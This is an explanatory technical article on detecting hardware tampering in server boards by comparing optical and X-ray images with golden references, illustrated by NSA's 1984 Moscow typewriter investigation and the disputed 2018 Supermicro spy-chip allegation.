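# X-ray and Optical Inspection of Server Boards Against Golden Reference Images

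## How a board is imaged and compared with a reference

Inspection against a golden reference checks electronic equipment for tampering. An inspector photographs a circuit board, X-rays it, or does both, then compares the images with those of a board the inspector believes is genuine, or with the design file the factory used to build the board. Engineers call the trusted board, image set or file the golden reference. The US National Security Agency X-rayed embassy typewriters in 1984 to look for tampering. Electronics factories use much the same technique every day to find bad solder joints. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would apply it to accelerator boards, which carry the chips that train and run AI models.

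Electrical testing, the main alternative to imaging, is narrower. An in-circuit test touches probes to points on the board and measures resistance or capacitance there, while a functional test feeds the board realistic signals and checks the output. Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Hack Explained*, point out that such tests catch only alterations that affect the points or functions under test. (The title refers to an allegation about the server maker Supermicro, which the companies involved denied.) Images can cover a whole board, so inspectors don't have to guess beforehand what an intruder might have changed. But images show only shape and material, so a person still has to work out what an unexpected part does.

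### What is on a server board

In a printed circuit board, sheets of copper, patterned into thin tracks called traces, alternate with sheets of glass-reinforced plastic. A via, a small copper-lined hole, joins traces on different layers. Some layers mainly spread power or ground across the board and are nearly solid copper. A via either touches such a layer or passes through a gap in it, and the circuit's behavior depends on which. In *X-ray Tomography Applications for Electronics*, Asadi shows both cases in X-ray slices of a four-layer board and also scans a commercial board with six layers. Server boards usually have more than six. Only the top and bottom layers are visible from outside, and a colored protective coating called the solder mask covers most of those.

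Both faces of a server board carry processors, memory, voltage regulators, connectors, and a very large number of resistors and capacitors, many smaller than a grain of rice. One board in *FPIC*, a collection of labeled board photographs (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022), has roughly 1,500 surface-mounted parts and 4,000 pieces of printed text.

Each chip comes in a package, which holds one or more silicon dies and connects them to the board. Older packages have metal legs around the edge, where a camera can photograph the solder. Most large modern chips use a ball-grid package, which has an array of solder balls on its underside, so the joints are hidden once the chip is in place.

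The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on the server board that lets an administrator log in remotely, restart the machine or reinstall its software, even when the main processor is off. Anyone who controls this chip has wide control over the server, so the parts and wiring near it deserve closer inspection than the rest of the board.

### What tampering leaves behind

An inspector may be looking for an added part, an altered trace or a counterfeit part, and each leaves different evidence. An implant is hardware that someone has added, or a part that someone has altered, without the owner's knowledge, in order to spy or interfere. An added chip takes up space and needs electrical connections, so it shows up as an object where the reference has bare board, or as a different object from the one in the reference. An altered trace is a change in the copper that may add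 no object, and it may be on an inner layer that no camera can see. Botero, Wilson and colleagues note in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* that a modified trace can keep every connection as designed and differ only in its electrical properties, so they want inspectors to compare trace widths and spacings as well as the wiring diagram.

A counterfeit part is a recycled, remarked, cloned or out-of-specification component sold as something it is not. It has the right shape and sits in the right place, so a picture of the whole board may miss the finer evidence that it is counterfeit. Jessurun and colleagues describe recyclers who heat scrap boards and pry the chips off, sometimes washing them in a river before resale. Experts look for the scratches and damage this handling leaves. Others compare the logo and lettering with those on a genuine chip, or X-ray the package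 to see inside.

The timing of tampering also matters. Mehta and colleagues distinguish seeding, which is altering boards during manufacture, from interdiction, which is intercepting finished equipment on its way to the customer. Tampering at the factory can reach the inner layers and affect a whole production run, including the board later chosen as the reference. Someone who intercepts a shipment can realistically change only what is on or near the surface of a finished board, one machine at a time, but does so after the factory's inspections are over. *DVQI* (2023), which describes an inspection system, explains that machines usually apply solder, place the small components and melt the solder in an oven. The optical check typically comes right after the oven, before larger components, wires and connectors are added. Factory images therefore can't reveal later changes to a board unless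 someone repeats the inspection at the destination.

### Cameras

Automated optical inspection (AOI) uses cameras and software to check a board's visible surface. It is fast and cheap, and Jessurun and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when it mostly checked bare boards and the photographic masks used to make them. In a modern factory, an engineer writes a program that lists what to measure, such as how far a part has shifted or rotated, and what range is acceptable. This works better for finding defects than for finding tampering, because a check of listed parts can pass a board that also carries an unlisted one. A search for implants therefore needs a comparison of the entire surface.

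Botero and colleagues call uneven illumination the most prominent source of noise in optical images of boards. Solder and metal caps are shiny, so a small change in the angle of a lamp moves the highlights. High magnification makes the problem worse because the operator has to stitch together many small pictures, each with slightly different brightness, but at low magnification the lettering on a resistor disappears. Some machines avoid part of the problem by projecting patterned light and measuring how the pattern bends, which produces a height map of the surface. The height map supplements the photograph because it cannot be used to read a part number.

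The inspector needs X-rays to see the solder balls under a ball-grid package, the inner copper layers and the inside of a package, because no optical method shows them.

### Flat X-ray images

An X-ray image is a shadow. The beam loses intensity as it crosses the board, according to the attenuation law

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity going in, I the intensity coming out, x the thickness of the material and μ its attenuation coefficient, a measure of how strongly it absorbs per unit of thickness. Equal thicknesses remove equal fractions. If 1 mm of some material passes half the beam, 2 mm pass a quarter and 10 mm about a thousandth.

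The coefficient μ is the product of the density ρ and the ratio μ/ρ, which NIST, the US standards agency, tabulates for the elements from hydrogen to uranium. At the energies common in board inspection, this ratio rises steeply with atomic number. The atomic number is 6 for carbon, the basis of plastics, 14 for silicon, 29 for copper, and 50 for tin, the main ingredient of most solder. Copper is also nearly four times as dense as silicon. Wiring and solder therefore stand out sharply, while an equal thickness of silicon or plastic barely shows. The X-ray image of a chip mostly shows its metal parts, which are the solder balls, the legs and the fine wires inside the package.

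When a ray crosses several materials, the exponents add up:

I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …))

The detector records only the total attenuation along each ray, so a flat X-ray superimposes every layer and the components on both faces, and a dark spot could lie on the front, on the back or in between. Flat X-rays are projections, not cross-sectional slices as Mehta and colleagues describe them. Because attenuation adds up along each ray, a reference image can help isolate a difference. If the suspect board equals the reference plus one extra object, the logarithm of the ratio between the two images leaves just the μx of that object, and everything common to both boards cancels. In practice, the cancellation is imperfect. An object with μx of 0.1 dims the beam by about 10 percent wherever it sits, but under a dense component so little of the beam gets through that random noise can hide a difference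 of that size.

Real X-ray tubes also emit a mixture of energies, and metal absorbs the lower-energy rays first. The remaining beam is more penetrating, an effect called beam hardening, so doubling the thickness of copper slightly less than doubles the exponent. Botero and colleagues list the resulting streaks and dark bands among the standard faults of X-ray images of boards. Operators reduce them by placing a sheet of aluminum or copper between the tube and the board to filter out the low-energy rays.

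Automated X-ray inspection (AXI) uses an X-ray machine on or beside the production line and software that evaluates the images. It usually inspects solder joints under packages.

### Laminography and computed tomography

To separate the layers, the inspector takes X-ray views from many directions, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from them. The image is made of voxels, small cubes that are the counterpart of pixels. The methods differ in which directions they use.

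Laminography is a form of tomography for flat objects. It takes views from a ring of tilted directions, so each ray passes through the board at a slant and never along its length. *A square cross-section FOV rotational CL (SC-CL) and its analytical reconstruction method* (2024) states that the method suits circuit boards because the rays need to cross only the board's thickness. By the attenuation law, if a 2 mm board transmits half of a beam that hits it squarely, a ray tilted 30 degrees from perpendicular travels 2.3 mm through the board and emerges at about 45 percent of its original intensity. A ray sent edge-on through 300 mm of the same material would emerge at about one part in 10⁴⁵.

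Without edge-on views, the computer has poor information about depth, so each feature smears upward and downward into its neighbors. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *LaminoDiff* how this smearing can obscure which layer a trace belongs to and whether a via is continuous, both of which matter to someone looking for altered wiring. They trained a generative AI model on 100 simulated boards to clean up the images. On three real boards it gave visibly crisper layers than the standard reconstruction, but they had no known-true layout of those boards to check against. An older kind of generative network in the same comparison added false breaks to traces and textures that did not exist. This is a serious objection to using learned clean-up in tampering inspections, because a program that fills in what boards normally look like could also hide the one place where a board is abnormal.

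Computed tomography (CT) takes views from all the way around the object, which gives the most complete image, with far less smearing in depth. It works very well on single chips and small boards, but less well on a large flat board, where X-rays travelling edge-on must pass through a long stretch of material. In *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system*, an engineer's account of a machine from the Japanese manufacturer Omron, Shichiro ranks flat X-ray as the quickest and poorest method, followed by a partial sweep of angles, then CT, which is the best but slowest and usually gives the board the highest dose. Dose is the radiation energy that the board absorbs per unit of mass, and some memory chips tolerate it badly. The industry uses the names of these methods more loosely than textbooks do. Omron calls its machine CT, but the board lies flat while the X-ray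 source and detector circle in parallel with it, which makes it laminography by the definition above.

Factories routinely X-ray assembled boards to examine solder joints, which are the brightest features in the image. Tracing thin copper on an inner layer beneath a field of solder balls is much harder. Jessurun and colleagues write that X-ray analysis developed for bare boards cannot be applied to assembled ones, because the mounted parts disturb the image. This is true for tracing inner-layer copper, but too strong as a general rule.

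### Magnification, and why detail is expensive

X-rays spread out from the source like light from a small lamp, so an object close to the source casts an enlarged shadow. The magnification is

M = source-to-detector distance / source-to-object distance

and the voxel size is the width of a detector pixel divided by M. With 50 µm pixels and a magnification of 10, the voxels measure 5 µm. The scanner that Liu and colleagues used comes close to this, with detector elements of 49.5 µm and distances of 201.63 and 19.32 mm. Asadi arrived at almost the same voxel by another route when scanning a single chip: 805.22 mm divided by 22.39 mm is a magnification of about 36, and the voxels came out at 5.56 µm.

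Increasing the magnification shrinks the field of view in the same proportion. A detector 2,000 pixels wide, with 50 µm pixels, measures 100 mm across, so at a magnification of 10 it covers 10 mm of board. A board 300 mm square would need 900 such fields without overlap. Software needs some overlap to stitch the fields together, and the 20 percent that Asadi allows raises the count to about 1,400. Liu and colleagues took 360 one-second views per field, or six minutes of exposure. At that rate, the board would take nearly six days. If the board were 2 mm thick, the finished image would contain about 1.4 trillion voxels and take up close to three terabytes at two bytes per voxel. Factory machines spend seconds on a field, but they are used for a narrower purpose.

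Scanning a whole board means accepting coarser detail. Asadi's scan of the six-layer commercial board used 48 µm voxels and took 18 hours, covering 12 overlapping fields at an hour and a half each. At that voxel size, a 100 µm trace is about two voxels wide, which is enough to follow it but hardly enough to measure it. Baker Hughes' *Principles of CT Operation* explains that in ordinary CT the object's width also limits magnification, because the entire object has to stay in view while it turns. A detector 2,000 pixels wide therefore cannot image a 300 mm board with voxels smaller than 150 µm, whatever the size of its pixels.

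The sharpness of an X-ray image depends on the size of the spot that emits the X-rays as well as on voxel size, because a larger spot blurs edges more. At high magnification, the blur measured on the object is nearly as wide as the spot, so a 20 µm spot blurs each edge across nearly four 5 µm voxels. Imaging the nanometer-scale wiring inside a chip requires different equipment.

### Kinds of golden reference

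The most direct reference is another board of the same model, imaged on the same machine with the same settings. Both images then contain the same imaging artifacts, most of which cancel when the images are compared. The main weakness is the difficulty of establishing that the reference board can be trusted. Botero and colleagues accept a device as golden if a trusted facility made it from a trusted layout, or if someone has verified it by full reverse engineering, and both options are expensive. A single reference board also cannot show how much untampered boards differ from one another.

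A design file records every trace and via on every layer and the position of each component, and it is independent of any board that someone might have altered. Unlike an X-ray image, it has perfectly sharp edges and no noise, so software must either simulate how the design would look under X-rays or convert the X-ray image into a drawing. Asadi converts the image by classifying each pixel as copper or background and stitching the pieces into a file that design software can read. The parts list, or bill of materials, contains less information than the design file: it names each component and, in fuller versions, gives its position. Comparing the list with a photograph can reveal an extra, missing or substituted part, but the list does not describe the copper.

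Those who have none of these, including most customers, can use a statistical model instead. Software learns from images of many boards what is normal and flags what is not. This captures ordinary variation, which a single reference board cannot, but it takes many images, and public collections are small. The one that Jessurun and colleagues assembled had 261 images of 93 boards. If a factory altered every board in a batch used for training, the model would also learn the alteration as normal, and more images from the same source would not help. A separate problem, which nuclear arms control has faced for decades, is who can be trusted to hold the reference when the owner and the inspector do not trust each other.

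### From two images to a list of differences

*ChangeChip* (Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren, 2021) presents a program whose steps are typical of the procedure. Its inputs are a photograph of a reference board and one of the board under inspection, and it first removes the background.

Next the program aligns the two pictures. It picks out distinctive points in each, such as the corner of a chip or the end of a printed letter, and pairs up those that look alike. It discards doubtful pairs and uses the rest to calculate the shift, rotation and stretch needed to lay one picture over the other. This calculation treats the board as flat, but real boards bow. In a three-dimensional image, if the copper layers are a tenth of a millimeter apart, a bow of half a millimeter makes a flat slice cut through five of them. Omron's machine measures the bow with a displacement sensor and adjusts the height of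 the slice to follow it.

The program then adjusts the brightness of one picture until its mix of light and dark tones matches the other's. This helps when a lamp has dimmed but does little about reflections. No correction can undo a change of viewpoint, because a camera that has moved photographs different sides of the same component. Fridman and colleagues advise keeping the camera, lights and board in fixed positions, which is easy in one laboratory but harder when the reference images come from another country.

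The program then subtracts one picture from the other in windows of five by five pixels, which is steadier than comparing single pixels, and sorts the windows into classes by how they differ. It discards the classes with the least difference, colors the rest by severity and shows the result to an expert. Other programs match features instead, checking whether each component in the reference has a counterpart of the same shape, color and lettering. Matching tolerates small shifts better, but subtraction can reveal things that nobody thought to list as a feature.

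The result then depends on the threshold above which a difference counts. An alarm on a genuine or sound board is a false call, and a fault or implant that the inspection fails to flag is an escape. Lowering the threshold produces more false calls, and raising it produces more escapes. If a photograph has 100 million pixels and noise exceeds the threshold at one pixel in a million, every genuine board will show about 100 suspicious dots. Dirt adds more. *Pseudo vs. True Defect Classification in Printed Circuits Boards using Wavelet Features* (2013) gives dust and light rust as typical harmless causes of alarms.

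False calls are a bigger problem when implants are rare. If 10 boards in a million carry an implant, and the inspection catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, inspectors will have to work through about 10,000 false calls to find the nine implants. Ordinary factories already have a similar problem. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) studied alarms from an optical inspection line where a person examines the flagged boards, and about 99 percent of the alarms in their data were false calls.

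A second program can filter out false alarms before a person sees them. Pfab and Rothering built several such programs, aiming to remove at least 40 percent of the false alarms while dismissing no more than 1 percent of the real defects. Two met the target on average in the initial test, but on boards from later in the same production record they dismissed between 5 and 15 percent of the real defects because the data had drifted. Those defects were accidental solder faults, and the factory had examples of them to learn from, whereas an inspector looking for implants may never have seen one.

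## The Moscow embassy typewriters, 1984

In 1984 the National Security Agency (NSA) removed almost everything electronic from the US embassy in Moscow and X-rayed it in Maryland. Project GUNMAN, as the operation was called, is the best documented case in which inspectors compared X-rays with known standards and found real implants. Soviet intelligence had hidden them in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, and the oldest had been in place for almost eight years. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), written for the agency's history office, reconstructs the project from internal reports and interviews with participants.

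### A tip from another government

In August 1983 NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy. Maneki does not name the country and says only that the bugged equipment was not a typewriter. The country was probably France. The Washington Post's *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say* (1985) describes a French embassy message from January 1983, published by a French magazine, that reported bugs in all the Moscow embassy's teleprinters. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* also identifies the French as the source of the tip.

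NSA sent analysts to examine the bug. Its parts must have come from a large and modern industry, so the analysts assumed the Soviets had made more than one. They also concluded that taking equipment apart and looking at it would usually miss such a bug unless the very best technicians did the work. The agency now had a strong reason to search but little idea what to look for. The implants it eventually found were very different from the one in the tip.

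### Eleven tons of equipment

In February 1984, President Reagan approved a plan to replace the embassy's equipment and examine the old machines in the United States, where NSA staff could be more thorough and the Soviets could not interfere. Maneki writes that the Soviets had poisoned or otherwise injured technicians who investigated bugs in other countries' embassies. Walter Deeley, NSA's head of communications security, gave his staff 100 days to replace the equipment.

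The embassy had no central inventory. A few trusted employees helped NSA get diagrams and blueprints, but analysts frequently found that a diagram did not match the equipment the supplier had delivered. This is a practical objection to using design files as golden references. If a manufacturer substitutes a part and nobody updates the drawing, an inspector will find a difference in every genuine unit that someone will have to explain.

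About ten tons of equipment went into the embassy and eleven tons came out. Staff carried most of it up and down the stairs because the Soviets had cut the power to the elevator, supposedly for maintenance. The ambassador told employees they were getting a communications upgrade.

An older NSA history of the Cold War calls the typewriters an afterthought and quotes the official in charge of the exchange, who would have shipped the rest of the equipment without them. The embassy used about 250 Selectrics, but IBM could spare only 50, so NSA replaced the machines in the most sensitive offices. The return shipment included 44 typewriters.

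Thirteen machines in Moscow turned out to carry implants. If NSA had picked 44 of the 250 at random, it would have had about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the 13. If the Soviets had bugged only one typewriter, the chance would have been 18 percent. Inspecting a fraction of a fleet can therefore work well against widespread tampering, if one find leads to a search of the rest, but it offers little protection against an intruder who needs only one machine.

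### The search at Fort Meade

At NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, inspectors looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the X-rays with known standards for it. They examined cipher machines and other controlled communications equipment in laboratories, and everything else in trailers. According to Crypto Museum, they removed every circuit board from the cipher machines and X-rayed it separately, much as an inspector of server boards would today.

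The main X-ray machine was a simple portable unit, roughly 8 by 6 inches and 12 to 15 inches long, which pointed at the floor. The operator put the item underneath it, on a sheet of film. This produced flat X-rays, and the inspectors had to find the differences by eye.

About 25 people worked on the search, six days a week. By the time of the discovery, they had used 10,000 sheets of a type of Polaroid film, and the company made only about 3,000 sheets of it a year. One analyst discouraged wide use of X-rays because film was so hard to get. NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, an earlier and once classified version of Maneki's history, records that the analyst was later thankful that a colleague had ignored the advice. Deeley was impatient enough to offer $5,000 to whoever found a bug.

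The team started with the cipher machines and other equipment from the communications center, where many of its members expected to find the bug. According to the older NSA history, they found nothing for two months. At six days a week, that is about 50 working days, or 1,250 person-days for a team of 25. The team would have used about 200 sheets of film a day. Maneki does not give a total cost or a radiation dose.

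### The find

One engineering technician often worked alone in a trailer at night and on weekends. When the team reached the typewriters, he took one apart, worked out where someone could have put a bug, and made an image of those areas to guide him. He could then take fewer but clearer X-rays of them.

On the evening of Monday, 23 July 1984, he noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. (In the older NSA history, the clue is a "ghostly gray" image of the power cord on the film. Crypto Museum treats the two as the same altered part.) He decided to X-ray the whole machine, and the film of the keyboard area showed a mass of circuits.

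The circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. The bar was a normal structural part of a Selectric, but the Soviets had replaced it with a hollow one that contained sensors, electronics and a radio transmitter. Even an engineer who later studied the replacement could not see that it opened. It was made of aluminum, which lets X-rays through about as easily as silicon does, so the circuits inside were easy to see on X-ray film. In the X-ray that Crypto Museum reproduces, six dark dots in the bar mark the sensors that picked up the movements of the typing mechanism.

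Even so, the engineers spent the next morning arguing about whether they had found a bug or just an anomaly. Some newer typewriters had memory, which could account for additional circuits. The location persuaded them, because there was no good reason for so many circuits to be inside a support bar. The X-ray had revealed a difference, but the engineers had to know how a Selectric worked and which versions IBM sold before they could call it an implant. Server board inspectors have the same difficulty whenever a manufacturer revises a board.

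Once investigators suspected a bug, they could make a much better comparison by taking apart a bugged typewriter and a clean one side by side, filming and photographing each part. The bugged machines had an extra screw and spring lug, a modified switch, and altered arms in the mechanism that turned and tilted the typing ball.

"I found that bug by luck," the technician recalled in the earlier version of the NSA history, adding that after so many X-rays, day after day, he could easily have missed it. This seems too modest, since he had planned his X-rays carefully and followed up an oddity that he could have dismissed. But fatigue was a serious problem. The team had looked at thousands of films without finding anything, which leads people to expect that the next film will be clean too. Maneki mentions no test with planted implants to measure how many the readers would miss, so the number found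 is a minimum.

Six of the 44 typewriters had implants. NSA then trained people from other agencies to look for the bug in the field, by eye and with X-rays, and they found seven more bugged machines in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. This search was far easier than the original because the inspectors now knew which part to examine and what it should look like. The older NSA history lists ten bugged machines in the first shipment instead of six, but gives the same total of 16. Maneki's figure of six is probably more accurate, because she worked from the agency's technical reports on the find.

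### Why the 1978 inspection failed

Six years earlier, a technician had examined typewriters at the Moscow embassy and found nothing. He assumed that any modification would be in the power system, so he X-rayed only the start capacitor, the switch and the motor. Maneki explains that the implants of the time ran on batteries, which left the power system unchanged.

The delivery dates show that this explanation is not quite complete. The dates come from Maneki, and the division of the Leningrad machines by date follows Crypto Museum's list.

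| Shipped | Destination | Bugged machines | Power for the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |

Of the four bugged typewriters that the Soviets had sent on to Moscow by the end of 1977, three had battery-powered bugs and one had a bug that ran on mains power. Either the technician did not examine the machine with the mains-powered bug, or he X-rayed its power parts and missed the change. In the other three, an X-ray of the bar would have shown the implant, but he X-rayed the wrong part.

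In 1978, inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney but could not work out what it was for. It was cut for 60 and 90 MHz, which turned out to be frequencies the typewriters transmitted on. John Bainbridge, a State Department security engineer who took part in the inspection, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that nobody understood the attack until 1984.

Routine radio sweeps also failed. Much of the equipment dated from the 1950s, the implants transmitted in very short bursts, and the Soviets could turn them off by remote control when an inspection team was around. X-rays have an advantage here because an implant looks the same on film whether it is on or off.

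The 1984 search could have failed as the 1978 search did. The technician who found the bug was also X-raying only selected parts, and his first clue, an extra coil, was also in the power system. By then ten of the 13 bugged machines in Moscow ran on mains power, which improved the odds, but a battery-powered machine would have had no extra coil to notice. The search succeeded because he X-rayed the entire typewriter after noticing the coil. An inspector who X-rays only the area around a server's baseboard management controller takes the same risk as the 1978 technician. That area is a sensible place to start, but a clean result there is almost no evidence about the rest of the board.

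### References made before deployment

The Soviets most likely installed the implants while their customs officials held the typewriters, before delivery to the embassy. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine. Equipment for classified work was supposed to travel with diplomatic couriers, but according to the older NSA history, a small percentage was shipped through ordinary channels with the office furniture. Because the tampering happened in transit rather than at the factory, untouched machines from IBM remained a good reference.

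NSA made reference records for the replacement equipment before any of it left the country. Staff first tested that each item worked. Inspectors in a second trailer then X-rayed it, took it apart and recorded any anomalies in a library of standards. The agency planned to bring equipment back from the field periodically and check it against these records.

A library of this kind lets the inspector compare an item with its own earlier X-ray instead of with another unit of the same model, so ordinary differences between units do not affect the result. An oddity already in the records, such as a factory repair, need not cause a false call years later. The main weakness is that an implant already present at the first inspection could become part of the reference, although NSA reduced this risk by dismantling every item. The method was also laborious, and the staff spent two months preparing some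 ten tons of equipment before any of it was used.

NSA added physical protection for the journey. Technicians coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering and packed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce. The staples in the burlap around the crates had microscopic markings, and light sensors in the shipping trailers recorded when anyone opened the door. As far as NSA could tell, nobody interfered with the shipment, so the operation never tested whether the library would have exposed an implant.

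Such measures also depend on the people who receive the protected material. In the spring of 1984, an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship and asked where the custodian kept his code material, which came in tamper-proof canisters inside plastic bags. The custodian praised the bags as excellent for storing fish bait. He had taken all the material out of its canisters at once, which defeated the protection.

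The State Department later adopted a similar approach. Congress provided $35 million for embassy security in fiscal year 1985, and the department spent part of its share on safer ways to buy, store, transport, install and repair typewriters and other equipment, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). In 1988 the department built a facility to inspect and pack all overseas-bound equipment that handles unencrypted text.

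## The Supermicro allegation of 2018

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on server boards from Supermicro, a company in San Jose, California, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. Both companies deny this, and nobody has publicly produced an affected board. In the Moscow case, NSA could compare a bugged typewriter with a clean one, but the people who inspected Supermicro's boards had only the magazine's description of a chip that may never have existed.

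### What Bloomberg reported

SiliconANGLE's *Supermicro says outside audit found no spy chips in motherboards* (2018) reports that Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people, six of whom it described as current or former senior national security officials. The security researcher Trammell Hudson quotes the main physical claims in *Modchips of the State*, the annotated transcript of a conference talk. Testers had allegedly found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not in the board's design. It supposedly communicated with the baseboard management controller and looked like a signal conditioning coupler, a small part that an inspector would expect to be passive, like a resistor or capacitor, with no transistors and no ability to compute. One person who had seen pictures said that in one case the chips were thin enough to lie between the layers of the board.

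Bloomberg alleged that operatives from a unit of the Chinese army had inserted the chips during manufacturing, and that the attack reached almost 30 companies. Apple supposedly found chips in the summer of 2015. Amazon supposedly found them in servers from Elemental, a company it was buying, and then, according to Computer Weekly, in a data center in Beijing. In *The Secret Life of Supply Chains*, the hardware analyst Sophia d'Antoine (2022) also lists among Bloomberg's claims an alleged implant inside a server's Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable. The connector reportedly had metal sides instead of the usual plastic ones.

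These descriptions cover at least three different objects, and an inspector would need to search for each differently. A camera could find an extra part on the surface, but the inspector needs X-rays or an electrical test to find a chip between the board's layers, and has to X-ray or open a connector.

Bloomberg's picture of the alleged implant was little help. Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, describes the pictured part in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* as having six pins and a ceramic package of roughly 1 by 2 mm. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, is sure that the picture was a mock-up. He notes in Securing Hardware's *Hardware Implants* that a coupler like the one pictured doesn't normally belong on a server board, so finding one would be very suspicious. Anyone comparing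 the board with its parts list would have noticed it. D'Antoine warns that searching for an exact match to the published description is likely to be ineffective.

Bloomberg published a sequel in February 2021. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021) relates that the article cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials on federal scrutiny of Supermicro's products, including an FBI investigation that began around 2012. *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (Vumetric, 2021) lists three alleged incidents. In 2010 the Defense Department supposedly found thousands of computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the server. In 2014 Intel supposedly found that hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. The third was an FBI warning to several companies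 in 2015.

Comparing images would not have detected the Intel attack, which changed no hardware. The Defense Department case is less clear. DatacenterDynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story* describes "secret chips", while Vumetric describes hidden code. An added chip can show up in an image, but a genuine chip with altered code looks the same as an unaltered one.

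### The denials

AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* states that the company had never found modified hardware or malicious chips on Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system. AWS had commissioned one outside security assessment before the purchase of Elemental. The assessors recommended some fixes but reported no problem with chips or hardware.

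Apple (2018) also denied ever finding malicious chips or contacting the FBI about them, and said it was under no gag order. Its best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a lab and concluded that it was an accident. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said staff had searched emails and the company's data center, financial and shipment records, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*. Gizmodo, citing BuzzFeed News, quotes a security engineer involved in the investigation who complained that nobody had given Apple a chip or a board to examine.

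A search of records that finds nothing is good evidence against the claim that Apple found chips and reported them, because such a find would have left emails and invoices. It is much weaker evidence that the boards were clean.

The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms' China hack denials* (2018). Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said he had seen no evidence of tampering. After Bloomberg's follow-up story, Supermicro (2021) quoted the NSA as saying that it stood by its 2018 comments and could not confirm that the newly alleged incident had occurred. China also denied the allegations, while Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

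All three companies had a commercial interest in denying the story (Supermicro's shares fell by more than 40 percent), and intelligence agencies do keep secrets. But the denials are specific, and a single board or document could have contradicted them. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought such an attack plausible but did not believe the story. He argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in bulk, a photograph would already have surfaced. This argument is strong because the attack allegedly affected almost 30 companies. FitzPatrick was confident that the story contained some truth, but also that details had been lost as it passed from person to person. The allegation remains unproven, and the claim that Apple and Amazon found the chips is probably false.

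Some academic papers treat the disputed allegation as fact. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) write in *PDNPulse* that implanted microchips allowed the infiltration of nearly 30 companies. Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, cite the Bloomberg story as a reference for board tampering without mentioning that anyone disputes it. Both papers propose ways to detect tampering by measuring a board's electrical impedance, and how well these methods work doesn't depend on whether the story is true. The mistake matters more to someone estimating how common implants are. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) is more careful and describes the story as an allegation that met with skepticism.

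### The audit Supermicro commissioned

Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm in October 2018 and announced on 11 December that the firm had found no evidence of malicious hardware. The firm had tested what Supermicro (2018) called a "representative sample" of its motherboards, including the type of board in Bloomberg's illustration, boards "purchased by companies referenced in the article", and more recent ones.

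Supermicro described the method only as a thorough examination and a range of functional tests. It did not publish the report, the number of boards or the cost, and it did not state in its letter whether the investigators used X-rays or what they compared the boards with. The Reuters article *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) cites a source who identified the firm as Nardello & Co and said it had also examined software and design files and looked for signals leaving the boards. Customers could ask for further details.

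Without knowing how many boards the firm tested, it is hard to say how much the clean result rules out. A random sample of 50 boards, for example, would almost certainly include an altered one if the factory had altered a tenth of them, but would more likely than not include none if it had altered one in a hundred. Bloomberg's story described an attack on particular customers, so the factory could have altered only a few boards.

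What the audit could detect also depends on which boards the firm tested. Menn's source spoke of versions that Supermicro had sold to Apple and Amazon. If these were boards of the same model from Supermicro's own stock, the audit could detect an implant added to every board of that model, but not one added only to a particular customer's order. Boards that Apple or Amazon had used would have been a far better test, but Supermicro's wording does not make clear whether the firm had any.

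### The River Loop teardown

River Loop Security, the firm where d'Antoine worked on the case, took Supermicro equipment apart to check Bloomberg's claims. It had no golden reference, and Supermicro had made no schematic available, so the analysts had to work out what each component and connection was for (River Loop Security, 2018). They removed the cases and the metal shields on the boards, and read whatever chip documentation they could find. They followed the traces by hand with high-resolution scans and electrical probes, and reconstructed parts of the list of connections. They X-rayed parts of the board to follow hidden traces and check for buried components.

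Without a reference, they relied on their judgment of what a server board should look like. For example, they would have been suspicious of a component connecting an external serial line to the storage controller, since the two are normally unconnected. They paid special attention to areas with wide control over the machine, such as the management controller, and compared the contents of the memory chips with published firmware.

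They found no suspicious chips, but Hudson describes some oddities they did find. Some labels printed on the board did not match the parts there, and at least one component sat on a test pad, a bare metal contact meant for a probe. An X-ray showed that the component was a passive inductor, a type of coil. Although an unexpected coil had led the technician to a real bug in the Moscow typewriters, this one cleared the suspect part because an inductor by itself cannot read or change data.

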